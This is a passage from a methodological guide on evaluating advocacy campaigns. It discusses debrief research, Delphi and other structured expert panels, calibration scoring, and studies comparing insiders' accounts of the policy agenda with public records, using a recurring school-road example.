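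Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an average effect of *d* = 0.67 on performance, meaning that the averages with and without a debrief differed by 0.67 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team that held debriefs would be ahead of about 75 percent of the teams that did not, compared with 50 percent if debriefs had no effect. The researchers report a 25 percent improvement in performance, but their percentages match this gain in rank, so the figure should not be read as a quarter more output. Without three unusually large results, the effect fell to 0.54, or 21 percent by the same measure.

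| Samples | Number | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.67 |
| All except three outliers | 43 | 0.54 |
| Simulated tasks | 40 | 0.70 |
| Real tasks | 6 | 0.56 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 |

The results favour using an outside facilitator, but two samples are too few to show how much worse a group does without one. Many of the studies did not assign teams at random, so some of the apparent benefit may come from differences between the teams that held debriefs and those that did not.

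For advocacy evaluators, the larger problem is that the studies measured how well people performed, not whether they described events accurately. A medical team can learn something useful from a discussion even if everyone misremembers who spoke first. The meta-analysis also does not directly support holding debriefs quickly, since Tannenbaum and Cerasoli list the time between an event and its review among the questions that earlier research had not adequately covered.

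Advocates also rarely get to repeat a task under similar conditions. After the 2007 defeat, Atlantic invited about 15 of the coalition's leaders to discuss what had gone wrong and what they needed next. The leaders planned a new campaign around communications, policy work, voter registration and field organising, and one called the meeting extremely helpful. But the campaign coincided with a deep recession and a Congress occupied with health care, and it won no comprehensive reform. This outcome doesn't show whether the meeting improved the leaders' performance.

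A review's purpose also matters. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded reviews held mainly to judge people, citing research that people share less information and become defensive when an assessment may have consequences for them. An advocacy debrief that a funder will read before renewing a grant resembles the reviews they excluded. The evaluator can reduce the pressure by withholding the notes from the funder and reporting only conclusions, which would also protect officials who spoke in confidence.

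### Using the notes to test a later claim

Debrief notes are most useful as evidence when evaluators date them and leave them unaltered. Suppose the parents walk a councillor along the school road on 12 May. At a debrief on 20 May, one parent reports that the councillor, who had always blamed reckless drivers, agreed that the road was too wide. In October the councillor tells the council that the road "invites speeding", and the parents say the walk changed her language.

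The October speech cannot have influenced notes written in May. The evaluator can therefore trust that the walk took place and that the parents reported the councillor's change of view at the time. The next step is to look for evidence against their claim. If the councillor used the same phrase in a meeting in February, the claim fails. If the council's engineer published a report on road widths in June and several councillors began quoting it, the report may explain her speech better. The claim is stronger if she repeats an unusual phrase that the notes attribute to the parents and that no other source was using.

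The notes should cover every meeting, including those that seemed to go badly, because advocates will later remember the ones that preceded a success. Suppose the debrief lists 9 councillors the parents met, and 4 of them change how they describe the road by October. If 3 of the 9 councillors the parents did not meet also change, the meetings probably made little difference. If none of them changes, the evidence that the meetings mattered is stronger, though by Fisher's exact test a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Since advocates tend to seek out officials who are already changing their minds, the evaluator should also ask at the debrief why the parents picked each councillor.

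Evaluators can also ask advocates at the debrief to predict what each official will do next. If the parents expect five councillors to speak for the scheme and only one does, the evaluator has reason to trust their other interpretations of private conversations less, including the support scores they give.

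## Delphi panels and other structured expert judgement

In a Delphi panel, informed people from outside the campaign answer questions anonymously, so they cannot sway one another through rank or persistence. Advocates in a debrief, by contrast, want the campaign to succeed and know what their colleagues think.

Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described the method's purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Their seven experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. They estimated how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, and nobody has been able to check the answer. A panel's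 judgement of how much a campaign mattered is similarly hard to check, so evaluators need to know how well panels do on questions whose answers can be checked.

### Two rounds on the school road

To find out how much attention the town council is giving the road outside the primary school, an evaluator starts by choosing panellists. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend between 5 and 20 people with different kinds of knowledge. This panel might include a local reporter, a retired councillor, the clerk who drafts the council's agendas and the manager of the bus company, but nobody from the parents' group or its funder.

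The evaluator then sends all nine panellists the same question, with a scale from 0 (no councillor is dealing with the road) to 10 (the road takes up more of the council's time than anything else). Each panellist replies privately with a number and a reason.

The first answers are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The evaluator sends back the median, 5, and the quartiles, 4 and 7, which mark off the middle half of the answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which panellists outside the quartiles, here those who said 2, 3, 8 and 9, must defend their answers or reconsider them. Rowe and Wright prefer to collect reasons from everyone, because people can give the same number for different reasons. One panellist may have said 4 because the council is waiting for a grant, and another because it has lost interest.

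After reading the summary and the reasons, the panellists answer again.

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |
| Quartiles | 4 and 7 | 4 and 6 |
| Standard deviation | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Panellists' average error if the true score is 5 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Panellists' average error if the true score is 8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

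The panellists' scores converged, but the answers don't show whether they became more accurate. If the right score is 5, the panellists more than halved their average error. If it is 8, their average error is unchanged, the median is still 3 points too low, and every score is now too low. The panellist who originally answered 8 and then moved towards the other eight may have been the clerk, the only member of the panel who sees every agenda.

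Before round one, the evaluator should also write down a rule for when to stop. Otherwise, an evaluator who wants a high score could stop after whichever round produced one. Rowe and Wright advise continuing until answers are stable, which usually takes no more than three rounds, and warn against adding rounds to force agreement. The rule might be to stop when the median moves by less than half a point and the gap between the quartiles changes by less than one point, or after round three at the latest. In the example, the median did not move but the gap shrank from 3 points to 2, so the panel would answer once more. Panellists tend to drop out with each extra round, and the busiest may go first.

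### Whether the second answers are better

In the late 1960s a RAND team tested the procedure on questions with known answers. Dalkey (1969) reports in *The Delphi Method* that the participants, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, saw the group's median and quartiles, and estimated again. The group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51, and did not change on 80, so it improved 64 percent of the time when it moved. Dalkey described the improvement as not particularly impressive, and it was much smaller than the convergence of the estimates.

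He also partly explained the improvement. Students who kept their first answer tended to have been more accurate than those who changed it. When less accurate people move towards the group, its average shifts towards the people who stood firm, and so usually towards the truth. But the median influenced each student far more than the right answer did. Delphi therefore depends on the best-informed people holding their position, and in the road example the clerk didn't. An evaluator can record who moved and, if the people who stood firm differ from the rest, publish their median alongside the panel's. On a political question, people who stand firm may be stubborn rather than well informed, so their reasons matter too.

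Convergence can also make a panel look more certain than it should. Dalkey found that, for the same spread of answers, the error was larger in round two than in round one, and concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". The round-one spread is therefore a better guide for a funder who wants to know how far experts disagree.

Even that spread may be too small. In two of the RAND experiments, students gave a low, a middle and a high estimate instead of a single number. Combining their ranges produced a spread about three times as wide as that of single estimates, and the wider spread was close to what the size of the groups' errors implied. Nine panellists might all score the road at 5 while each thinks anything from 2 to 8 is possible, and asking them for a range takes only a few more seconds.

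Rowe and Wright's review *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999) found that Delphi panels were more accurate than the average of separate people's answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. The panels were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. They had no consistent advantage over other structured ways of consulting a group.

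The 12-to-2 tally overstates the support for Delphi. Rowe and Wright report that only five of the 12 studies found significant gains in accuracy from round to round, and two of those may have analysed the same data. The other seven gave qualified support, for example because Delphi did better on most questions but not by a statistically significant margin. The tally also gives small and large gains equal weight. Averaging already removes much of the individual error, so an evaluator who cannot get busy people to answer three times may get most of the benefit from a single anonymous survey.

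The evidence on sending panellists each other's reasons is mixed. Dalkey's one controlled test found that it did not make answers more accurate. In a later experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who received reasons changed their answers less often than people who received averages or nothing, but the changes they made tended to move them closer to the truth. Reasons are probably more useful to a panel of policy insiders than to Dalkey's students, who had few facts to exchange when guessing the number of telephones in Africa. A council clerk, for example, may know that the road is on next month's agenda, which could change everybody's answer.

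Most of the studies used students, simplified the procedure and asked questions unlike an evaluator's. Panelists' knowledge of the subject seems to matter. In an experiment that Rowe and Wright describe, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. Another panel got better at judging when an event would happen but not whether it would. Rowe and Wright also cite evidence that expert opinion is more useful for assessing present conditions than for predicting change. If this holds for policy, a panel should be better at judging how much attention the council gives the road today than at forecasting the vote.

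### Whether another panel would agree

An evaluator usually runs one panel, and a funder needs to know how much the result depended on who was on it. In the road example, the first answers averaged 5.3. If the nine panellists were a random sample of informed people, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 3.5 to 7.1, so another panel of nine could easily have concluded that the council was hardly interested or very interested.

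Running the same calculation on the second-round answers gives a much narrower interval, from about 4.3 to 5.9, but this is an error because the formula assumes that people answered independently. By round two, each panellist had seen what the others thought. A different panel would also have converged, but perhaps on a different number.

Medical researchers have tested this directly on the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, a modified Delphi procedure in which a panel of doctors and other specialists judges when an operation is justified. Panellists privately score a long list of clinical situations from 1 to 9, meet to discuss the scores, then privately score the situations again. According to the *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, a median of 1 to 3 makes the operation inappropriate in that situation, 4 to 6 uncertain, and 7 to 9 appropriate, provided the panellists don't disagree too widely.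 By one definition, they disagree when at least one score is from 1 to 3 and at least one is from 7 to 9.

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, set up three separate nine-member panels for each of two treatments, surgery or similar procedures to restore blood flow to the heart, and hysterectomy. All three panels for a treatment scored the same situations. The researchers then measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance:

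kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when panels always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

| Judgement | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure inappropriate or not | 94 to 96 percent | 0.52 |
| Heart procedure necessary or not | 92 to 93 percent | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate or not | 70 to 88 percent | 0.51 |

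The heart panels agreed about 95 percent of the time on which procedures were inappropriate, yet kappa was only 0.52. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 90 percent, which would happen if the panels rated very few situations inappropriate, because two panels that almost always answer "no" will usually match. An advocacy evaluator who asks two panels which of 50 issues are on a legislature's agenda would also see high chance agreement, because most issues aren't on it.

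Modest disagreements between panels had large effects. When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to patient records, the proportion of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100 percent, which presumably means that one panel's criteria flagged twice as many patients as another's. They concluded that the method could help compare groups of patients but should not by itself direct any one patient's care. A foundation that renews a grant only if a panel scores the issue at 7 or more is using the panel for the kind of individual decision they warned against.

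Conditions were also favourable because the researchers drew panellists at random from lists nominated by medical specialty societies, and the panels judged situations described in detail. Evaluators tend to pick panellists they know. *Quality Indicators for Transition from Pediatric to Adult Care for Youth*, a proposal for an online study, proposes dividing participants into two panels, comparing the results, and reporting how well the findings replicate. Advocacy evaluators could do the same. Two panels of nine that answer separately would be more informative than one panel of 18, because the gap between their medians shows how much the result depends on who took part.

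### Testing the experts, or letting them talk

A standard Delphi panel gives everyone's answer equal weight, although the clerk probably knows more about the council's agenda than the bus manager does. Asking panellists to rate their own expertise doesn't reliably solve this. Rowe and Wright found that self-ratings had a little validity in some studies and no relation to actual expertise in several others.

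Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that tests experts instead. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers "seed" questions whose answers the evaluator knows, or soon will, but the expert doesn't. For the council, these might be how many planning objections it received last year or how many minutes its last budget debate took. The expert gives three estimates for each question: a low one with a 5 percent chance that the truth is below it, a middle one with a 50 percent chance, and a high one with a 95 percent chance.

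If these ranges are honest and accurate, about 5 percent of the true answers should fall below the low estimates, 45 percent between low and middle, 45 percent between middle and high, and 5 percent above the high estimates. Let *p* stand for these expected shares, *s* for the shares the expert actually gets, and *N* for the number of seed questions. The method computes

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

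and finds the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the expert's calibration score.

Suppose there are ten seed questions, and the true answers fall into the clerk's four bands 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. The formula gives 0.9, and the calibration score is 0.83. The reporter's ranges are too narrow, and the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. The formula gives 15.0, and the score is 0.002. The method multiplies calibration by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. Experts below a chosen calibration threshold, say 0.05, get no weight, so the reporter's view of the road would not count.

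How well such tests identify the right people depends partly on the number of questions. In Dalkey's experiments, students' accuracy on the odd-numbered questions correlated only about 0.4 to 0.6 with their accuracy on the even-numbered ones. By the Spearman–Brown formula, with questions in place of raters, a full 20-question test would have a reliability between 0.57 and 0.75. Ten questions may be enough to identify a badly overconfident expert, but they are too few to rank the others reliably. Rowe and Wright recommend weighting experts equally because good records of past performance are seldom available, and where they are, a statistical model may do better than any panel.

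A harder problem for advocacy is finding seed questions that resemble the real one. An expert who knows the number of planning objections might also understand the council's priorities, but is less likely to know whether the parents' group caused those priorities.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), developed at the University of Melbourne, keeps Delphi's private answers but adds a discussion. Experts look into the question, privately give a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, and say how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. A facilitator shows them the anonymised answers, and they discuss what the question means and what evidence they have, without having to agree. Each expert then gives a final private estimate, and the facilitator averages them.

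Its closest relative in the older research is the nominal group technique, which also places a discussion between private estimates. Rowe and Wright cite six comparisons of that technique with Delphi. The nominal group technique was more accurate in two, Delphi was more accurate in one, and three found no notable difference. The choice can therefore depend on the setting. Ecologists estimating a bird population lose little by talking openly. But the council's clerk may be willing to write anonymously that the council leader has already dropped the road, and unwilling to say so on a conference call with a reporter.

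### Panels in evaluations of policy influence

Delphi panels seem to be rare in advocacy evaluation. Neither Coffman and Reed's brief nor Cabaj's guide has an entry for them, and there appears to be no published evaluation in which a Delphi panel scored an issue's salience before and after a campaign. Many medical researchers treat the method as a gold standard, but that doesn't show how it would perform in advocacy evaluation. RAND found too little guidance on running panels rigorously, even in the general literature.

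The nearest published example comes from public health research. Cohen, Schroeder and colleagues (2015), in *Does health intervention research have real world policy and practice impacts*, examined whether projects paid for by Australia's main medical research funder had changed policy or practice. They studied 50 projects, using two surveys and an interview with each lead researcher, and looked for documents to confirm the researchers' claims. They judged that 19 projects had made some difference outside research.

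Twelve panellists then scored those 19. All were experienced in this type of research, six came from outside the study, and four were current or former government health policymakers. After reading a summary of two or three pages on each project, they spent a day hearing each case presented, asking questions, and entering their scores on handheld keypads, so nobody had to announce a view. They scored each case from 1 to 9 on four things: how well other evidence corroborated the claimed impact, how clearly the research had led to it, how widely it had spread, and how important it was.

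The separate scores for corroboration and for the link to the research are the most useful part for advocacy evaluators, because a single "impact" score would hide the difference between the two. A parents' group, for example, may have excellent evidence that the council adopted a new design but very little evidence that its campaign was the reason.

Cohen and colleagues reported that the projects were evenly spread between high, medium and low impact. If they made those groups by ranking the projects and dividing them into thirds, the even spread is a result of that division and is not evidence about the research. They also could not always find documents to confirm what lead researchers had told them, and recommended that future studies ask the findings' intended users. A panel's scores can be no more reliable than the summaries it reads. The panel voted once and saw no feedback, so this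 was structured scoring, not Delphi.

Other panels have helped to choose policies. In *Policy options to facilitate cancer genomic variant data sharing*, 22 panellists, including policy scholars, clinicians and patients' representatives, took part in a "policy Delphi", which aims to draw out the arguments for and against each option rather than reach agreement. In *Setting and prioritizing evidence-informed policies to control childhood obesity in Iran*, policymakers and others scored options over three rounds. The researchers acknowledged that people with more at stake may be keener to take part, and that panellists who see the majority's answer may adopt it. Both problems would be worse in an advocacy evaluation, where the people who know most about a campaign usually supported or opposed it.

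In a Delphi study between November 1970 and April 1971, CIA employees scored how much priority they thought the Soviet Union would give to improving various strategic capabilities over the next 5 to 15 years. This is close to asking a panel how high an issue stands on a legislature's agenda, since in both cases outsiders judge what decision makers care about. The agency cautioned that the conclusions came from one particular method.

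Evaluators more often use contribution analysis to judge contribution. They write down the steps by which advocacy was supposed to change policy, collect evidence on each step, and consider what else could have caused the change. *Contribution of the Alive & Thrive–UNICEF advocacy efforts* uses this approach to evaluate work on infant feeding in Southeast Asia by UNICEF and Alive & Thrive, a nutrition programme, and concludes that the advocacy made a difference. A panel could complement such a study by scoring the evidence for each step separately, without seeing the evaluators' conclusion. If the panellists rated the rival explanations as highly as the campaign, the evaluators would have to address those explanations.

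### Which answers an evaluator can check

An evaluator can ask a panel where an issue stands, whether its framing has changed, or how much a campaign contributed. The panel may answer all three questions on the same numerical scale, but the answers differ in whether anyone can verify them.

| Question for the panel | Can an outcome check it? | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the road stand on the council's agenda? | Yes, if the question names something countable | Interviews with councillors, council agendas, time spent in meetings |
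| Do councillors describe the problem differently? | Partly | Speeches and interviews, coded by people who don't know the date |
| How much did the parents' campaign contribute? | No, for a single campaign | Only the facts and forecasts behind the estimate |

An evaluator can ask a panel "How many of the 20 councillors would name the road if you asked them for the town's three most pressing issues?" and check the estimate by asking the councillors. A salience score of 5 out of 10 can't be checked, because it doesn't correspond to anything observable. Rowe and Wright also recommend asking for frequencies, such as the number of councillors out of 20, instead of probabilities, because people reason about frequencies more accurately. Once the evaluator has checked a few such estimates against interviews, a panel might replace some later waves of interviews. If the panel said 8 councillors and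 the interviews found 3, the evaluator would know not to rely on the panel.

To measure a change in framing, an evaluator can ask panellists at two different times how many councillors would blame the problem on the road's width, then compare the answers. This is better than asking "has the way councillors describe the road changed since last year?", which invites panellists to reconstruct last year from memory after they have learned that somebody has been campaigning. The evaluator can then see whether councillors' speeches moved in the same direction, but this is only a partial check, since councillors may say one thing in public and another to panellists.

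To estimate a campaign's contribution, a panel has to judge what would have happened without it. Suppose the panel estimates before the vote that the council has a 60 percent chance of approving the new design with the campaign and a 40 percent chance without it, a contribution of 20 percentage points. If the council then votes yes, that is only slight evidence for the 60 percent estimate, since one vote can't distinguish a 60 percent chance from a 90 percent chance. It is no evidence about the 40 percent estimate, because the campaign took place. Asking before the vote at least prevents the result from influencing the estimates.

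Only a funder with many similar campaigns could test such estimates, by randomly choosing which towns to support. Even then, it would need a large number of towns. With 20 supported towns and 20 unsupported ones, if the true approval rates were 60 percent with support and 40 percent without, the difference would be statistically significant only about one time in four.

For a single campaign, the evaluator can check the reasons panellists give. If a panellist credits the parents because the council used their engineer's drawing, the evaluator can compare that drawing with the council's design. The evaluator can also include a plausible group that took no part, as Whitehurst and colleagues did in their survey, and see how much credit the panel gives it.

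## How insiders' accounts of attention compare with the record

Evaluators can check some of what insiders tell them against records of hearings, parliamentary questions and laws. Political scientists have made such comparisons for decades, usually to find out who sets the policy agenda. Their work suggests that insiders are better at naming the issues on the agenda than at explaining how those issues got there.

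### Kingdon's interviews in Washington

The political scientist John Kingdon wanted to know why the US federal government takes up some problems and ignores others. Every year from 1976 to 1979, he interviewed congressional staff, officials, lobbyists, researchers and others who worked on health or transport, completing 247 interviews in total. He published the results in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984).

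Kingdon asked people which problems they and others in their field were most occupied with, a question much like the one that opens a bellwether interview. But he had no client with an issue to promote, so he had nothing to conceal. His interviewees were also specialists, whereas a bellwether study includes people from outside the field.

Kingdon graded how important each subject and each type of participant was in an interview, so a passing reference counted for less than a long discussion. An evaluator who records only whether a leader named an issue loses that information. If a transport official discusses trucking rules for twenty minutes and briefly mentions rail safety, the evaluator would record both issues without showing that only trucking rules are taking up her time.

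The mass media came up as important in only 26 percent of Kingdon's interviews, according to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary. Interest groups ranked high, though more often for blocking change than for promoting new issues. Kingdon concluded that the media mostly reported what the government was already doing, and that examples of their importance were "fairly rare" (quoted in Walgrave and Van Aelst 2006, *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*).

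His methods appendix also covers case studies and measures of agenda status that did not come from interviews. A separate study of records supported the same conclusion about the role of the press. Walgrave and Van Aelst report that Walker (1977) studied three safety laws passed by the US Senate and found that *The New York Times* had followed the legislative process instead of leading it.

If newspapers follow legislators, committee staff will know about an issue before it appears in the paper, so evaluators who interview them will detect a rise in attention earlier than those who count articles. However, three laws from one period are not enough to show that this is a general pattern, and insiders elsewhere have described the media as far more influential.

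### What European politicians said about the media

Van Aelst and Walgrave (2011), in *Minimal or Massive*, compared two ways of measuring the media's power over the political agenda. For one, they surveyed 531 members of parliament in four countries on whether they agreed that the media decide which issues are important and politics has little say.

| Country | MPs who replied | Response rate | When they replied | Nearest election | Agreed that the media decide |
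|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 158 | 45% | November 2007 to March 2008 | September 2006 | 76% |
| Belgium (Flanders) | 191 | 85% | February to March 2006 | June 2007 | 72% |
| Netherlands | 103 | 50% | September 2006 to January 2007 | November 2006 | 51% |
| Denmark | 79 | 45% | December 2007 to January 2008 | November 2007 | 47% |

The statement was leading, and Van Aelst and Walgrave acknowledged that some MPs may have agreed because they think politicians *ought* not to control the news. But a more neutral question, about how often various actors succeed in putting a new problem at the top of the agenda, gave similar results. Eighty percent of MPs said that radio and television often do, and two thirds said the same of the written press. On average, MPs in all four countries rated radio and television about level with the prime minister and above cabinet ministers, parties, interest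 groups and themselves.

### What the records showed

The other method, time-series analysis, uses dated records to test whether media coverage of an issue comes before political activity on it. For example, *Loss of Parliamentary Control Due to Mediatization and Europeanization* (Van Noije, Kleinnijenhuis and Oegema, 2008) uses newspapers and parliamentary debates on four issues, covering fifteen years in Britain and eight in the Netherlands.

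The analysis has to allow for the fact that politicians tend to keep talking about whatever they were talking about last week. For the road outside the primary school, a simple model of the number of questions that councillors ask about it each week might be

questions this week = 0.7 × questions last week + 0.1 × newspaper stories last week + everything else

The 0.7 measures the council's tendency to return to a subject, and the 0.1 measures the newspaper's separate effect. If the 0.1 were zero, the newspaper's stories would not improve a prediction based on the council's past behaviour.

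Van Aelst and Walgrave summarised 19 such studies. Eight found that at least one news outlet had a considerable effect on a political agenda, four found some effect, and seven found a weak effect or none. The effects were usually modest, and stronger on what politicians said than on measures with tangible consequences. Most studies that tested both directions found that the media influenced politics more than the reverse, but coverage still explained only a small part of the changes in political attention.

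A small coefficient can produce a larger total effect over time. In the road model, ten extra stories in one week lead to one extra question the next week. Because councillors return to subjects, that question leads to another 0.7 the week after, then 0.49, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 questions. If newspapers also return to subjects, so that each story leads to half a story the following week, the ten stories become 20 and the questions become about 6.7. A councillor would remember all those stories and questions, while a researcher who reported only the 0.1 coefficient would understate the newspapers' influence.

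The two methods measure somewhat different things, so they may disagree less than they appear to. MPs reported how often the media succeed in raising a new problem, while the time series measured the share of variation in attention that media coverage can explain. Both could be right if the media put a few memorable issues on the agenda and had little effect on the rest.

But the methods also disagreed about which media matter more, and this disagreement is harder to explain. MPs thought that television and radio set the agenda more often than newspapers did, whereas earlier time-series work had found that newspapers had more effect. Van Aelst and Walgrave suggest that television's general importance to politicians influenced their answers about the agenda.

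### Why the accounts differ

Van Aelst and Walgrave offered six explanations for the gap and did not claim to know which mattered most. Several concern errors that MPs may make.

MPs may credit a newspaper with raising an issue that another politician gave it. More than four in five political journalists in the four countries, and two thirds of the MPs, agreed that politicians use journalists by leaking to them. If the council leader leaks the accident figures for the school road and the local paper prints them, other councillors will think the pressure comes from the paper. Most time-series studies would make the same mistake, because they track questions in parliament and leave out what the government did beforehand.

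Individual MPs also face many news outlets that copy one another, and the combined coverage may feel irresistible even when each outlet has little influence. MPs may not separate the media's power over issues from its power over careers, as those who strongly believed that the media set the agenda also tended to believe that the media can make or break politicians.

Van Aelst and Walgrave thought MPs might credit the media with power mainly because they are weak themselves and blame the media for their own failure to get attention. MPs who disliked the quality of political coverage did attribute more power to the media. But committee chairs and members of governing parties did not credit the media with less power than other MPs did, as they should have if weakness were the main cause. Van Aelst and Walgrave proposed surveying ministers, who have more power, to test the idea properly.

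Another explanation is that the records leave out decisions not to raise an issue. An MP may drop an issue because they expect no journalist to cover it. The MP knows about that decision, but it doesn't appear in a time series of questions asked.

The differences between countries suggested that MPs' perceptions were partly accurate. Swedish MPs rated themselves as especially weak, and barely 8 percent of Swedish political journalists thought that MPs often succeeded in getting a new problem onto the agenda. The share was three to five times as high in the other countries. Sweden also has 349 MPs competing for attention, compared with 150 in the Netherlands. But journalists are insiders too, and may share the politicians' beliefs. The timing of the surveys could also explain the differences. Danish and Dutch MPs, who credited the media with the least influence, answered around the time of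 an election, and Walgrave (2008) had noted in *Again, the Almighty Mass Media* that the media seem to affect the political agenda less during campaigns. Van Aelst and Walgrave thought election timing had a limited effect on the answers, but with only four countries they could not separate it from the effect of parliament size.

Insiders do not always overrate the media. *Understanding Local Policymaking* coded 271 interviews with people involved in local policy in three areas on the US Gulf Coast and found that the media had little power over the agenda, while government actors and interest groups had more. These interviews, like Kingdon's, let people describe how policy was made in their own field, whereas the European survey gave MPs a list that included the media. As the experiments on closed questions showed, a list brings out answers that people rarely volunteer. The results may also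 differ because of the places and people studied, since a backbench MP is further from most decisions than a senior official. The 40 interviews with British MPs in Davis (2007), *Investigating Journalist Influences on Political Issue Agendas at Westminster*, are harder to classify. Van Aelst and Walgrave read them as broadly supporting their own survey, though in a less straightforward way.

In this research, politicians' general beliefs about what drives the agenda were hard to reconcile with records, but none of the studies found that politicians were wrong about which issues were on it. Van Aelst and Walgrave recommend asking politicians about specific cases and their own behaviour, which suits advocacy evaluation well. "How did you first hear about the school road?" is a better question than "How influential was the parents' group?", and the evaluator can often check the answer.

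### A random sample of ordinary issues

Kingdon's question, like the bellwether question, leads people to name prominent issues. In the late 1990s a team of American political scientists set out to study typical issues. *Advocacy and Policy Argumentation* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2000) describes their method.

The researchers started from the reports that lobbyists filed with the Senate in 1996. An organisation that reported lobbying on five issues went into the pool five times, so the most active organisations were the most likely to be drawn. The researchers drew organisations at random, interviewed a representative of each, and asked about the issue that person had worked on most recently, which kept lobbyists from choosing an issue that made them look important.

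By August 2000, 60 of the 93 organisations the team had approached had supplied an issue. The team then approached 218 of the main people on each side, in and out of government, and completed 191 interviews. Managed care reform took 15 interviews, while eight issues took only two each, mostly because nobody opposed the proposal. The team planned to contact some respondents again after about 18 months. The sample was not perfectly representative, since the first 14 issues came from a pilot study of health lobbying and the team left out organisations with no office in the Washington area.

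The interviews and the public record largely confirmed each other. Baumgartner and colleagues found public documents on almost every issue that lobbyists named, but the amount varied enormously. There was a great deal on trade relations with China, and little on protecting health workers from needlestick injuries or on Medicare's payment rates for clinical social workers. Congress passed a law on needlestick injuries a few months after the team presented its paper, though an evaluator who counted articles and speeches might have concluded that the issue was dead.

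The finished study covered 98 issues. On roughly 60 percent of them, policy had not changed after four years, although lobbyists were working on every issue. When policy did change, the change was more often large than small.

These results give evaluators a base rate, or how often policy changes in ordinary cases. If a foundation supports one typical campaign for four years and its money makes no difference, policy will still change about 40 percent of the time. If the money works well and raises the chance to 55 percent, policy will stay the same 45 percent of the time. Whether a single law changes is therefore weak evidence of whether the grant worked. Most grants last less than four years, which leaves even less time for a law to change.

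Evaluators who study only rising issues will misjudge how often issues fail to move. Suppose 100 issues are before a state legislature, and an evaluator picks the ten that leaders name most often this year. Some rank high because of a recent scandal or accident and will fall back next year whatever the advocates do, but the evaluator may blame the campaign for the decline. Another evaluator may look only at issues that became law, find that leaders had named most of them beforehand, and conclude that mentions lead to laws. To test that conclusion, she would also need to know how many of the issues leaders named did not become law.

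A smaller version of the random sample would help with both problems. Many governments publish lobbying registers, and an evaluator could draw 20 issues at random from one, then follow them through hearings and bills alongside the funder's issue. This needs no extra interviews. If the funder's issue gets two hearings in three years and the typical issue gets none, the funder has learned that its issue received more attention than most, which a bellwether study could not have shown.

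### Judgement or systematic tools

Evaluators disagree about how far to rely on insiders and how far on records, because insiders can be wrong about causes and records miss a lot. Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former policy director at a large foundation, made the best-known case for judgement in a 2011 essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

Teles and Schmitt started from two American campaigns. Advocates of health care reform and of a cap on carbon emissions both worked for over a decade with large budgets, broad coalitions and support from business. Congress passed health reform in 2010, but the climate legislation never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt suggested that the difference may have been mainly luck. Tactics also stop working once opponents copy or counter them. Flooding Congress with phone calls, for example, showed mass support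 until everybody did it. They concluded that evaluators could identify few if any best practices in advocacy.

Teles and Schmitt argued that evaluation is "trained judgment". Their model was the foreign intelligence analyst, who reads official reports knowing that they have gaps, talks to insiders whom she trusts to different degrees, and learns even from lies. Such an evaluator needs contacts built up over years, because advocates admit their difficulties only to people they trust and may tell little to a consultant hired by a foundation. They also wanted funders to judge organisations by their ability to adapt, and to assess a whole portfolio of grants over the longest feasible period instead of asking whether one project had worked.

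Several evaluators replied on the journal's website. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation objected that the essay cited none of the methods and case studies the field had produced over the previous decade. Lisa Ranghelli of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, an American organisation that monitors foundations, pointed out that her group already did much of what Teles and Schmitt wanted. It had assessed sets of advocacy organisations across 13 states, each over five years, and checked their claims with policymakers, other groups and the media.

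Teles and Schmitt argued that many of the evaluation tools hid judgement instead of replacing it. One guide listed 43 possible activities, interim outcomes and impacts, and evaluators could choose freely among them to build a "logic model", a diagram of how a campaign is meant to work. Teles and Schmitt also thought that most tools recorded progress but neglected the opposition. This is a fair criticism of policymaker ratings, which give opponents and silent members the same score.

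The case for using insiders' accounts is strongest where records are thin. A count of speeches would not reveal that a council leader had leaked accident figures, or that a councillor had dropped a road issue because she expected no coverage, but someone with good contacts might learn both. Similarly, researchers ask experts to estimate EU negotiators' positions because official documents often don't show what governments want.

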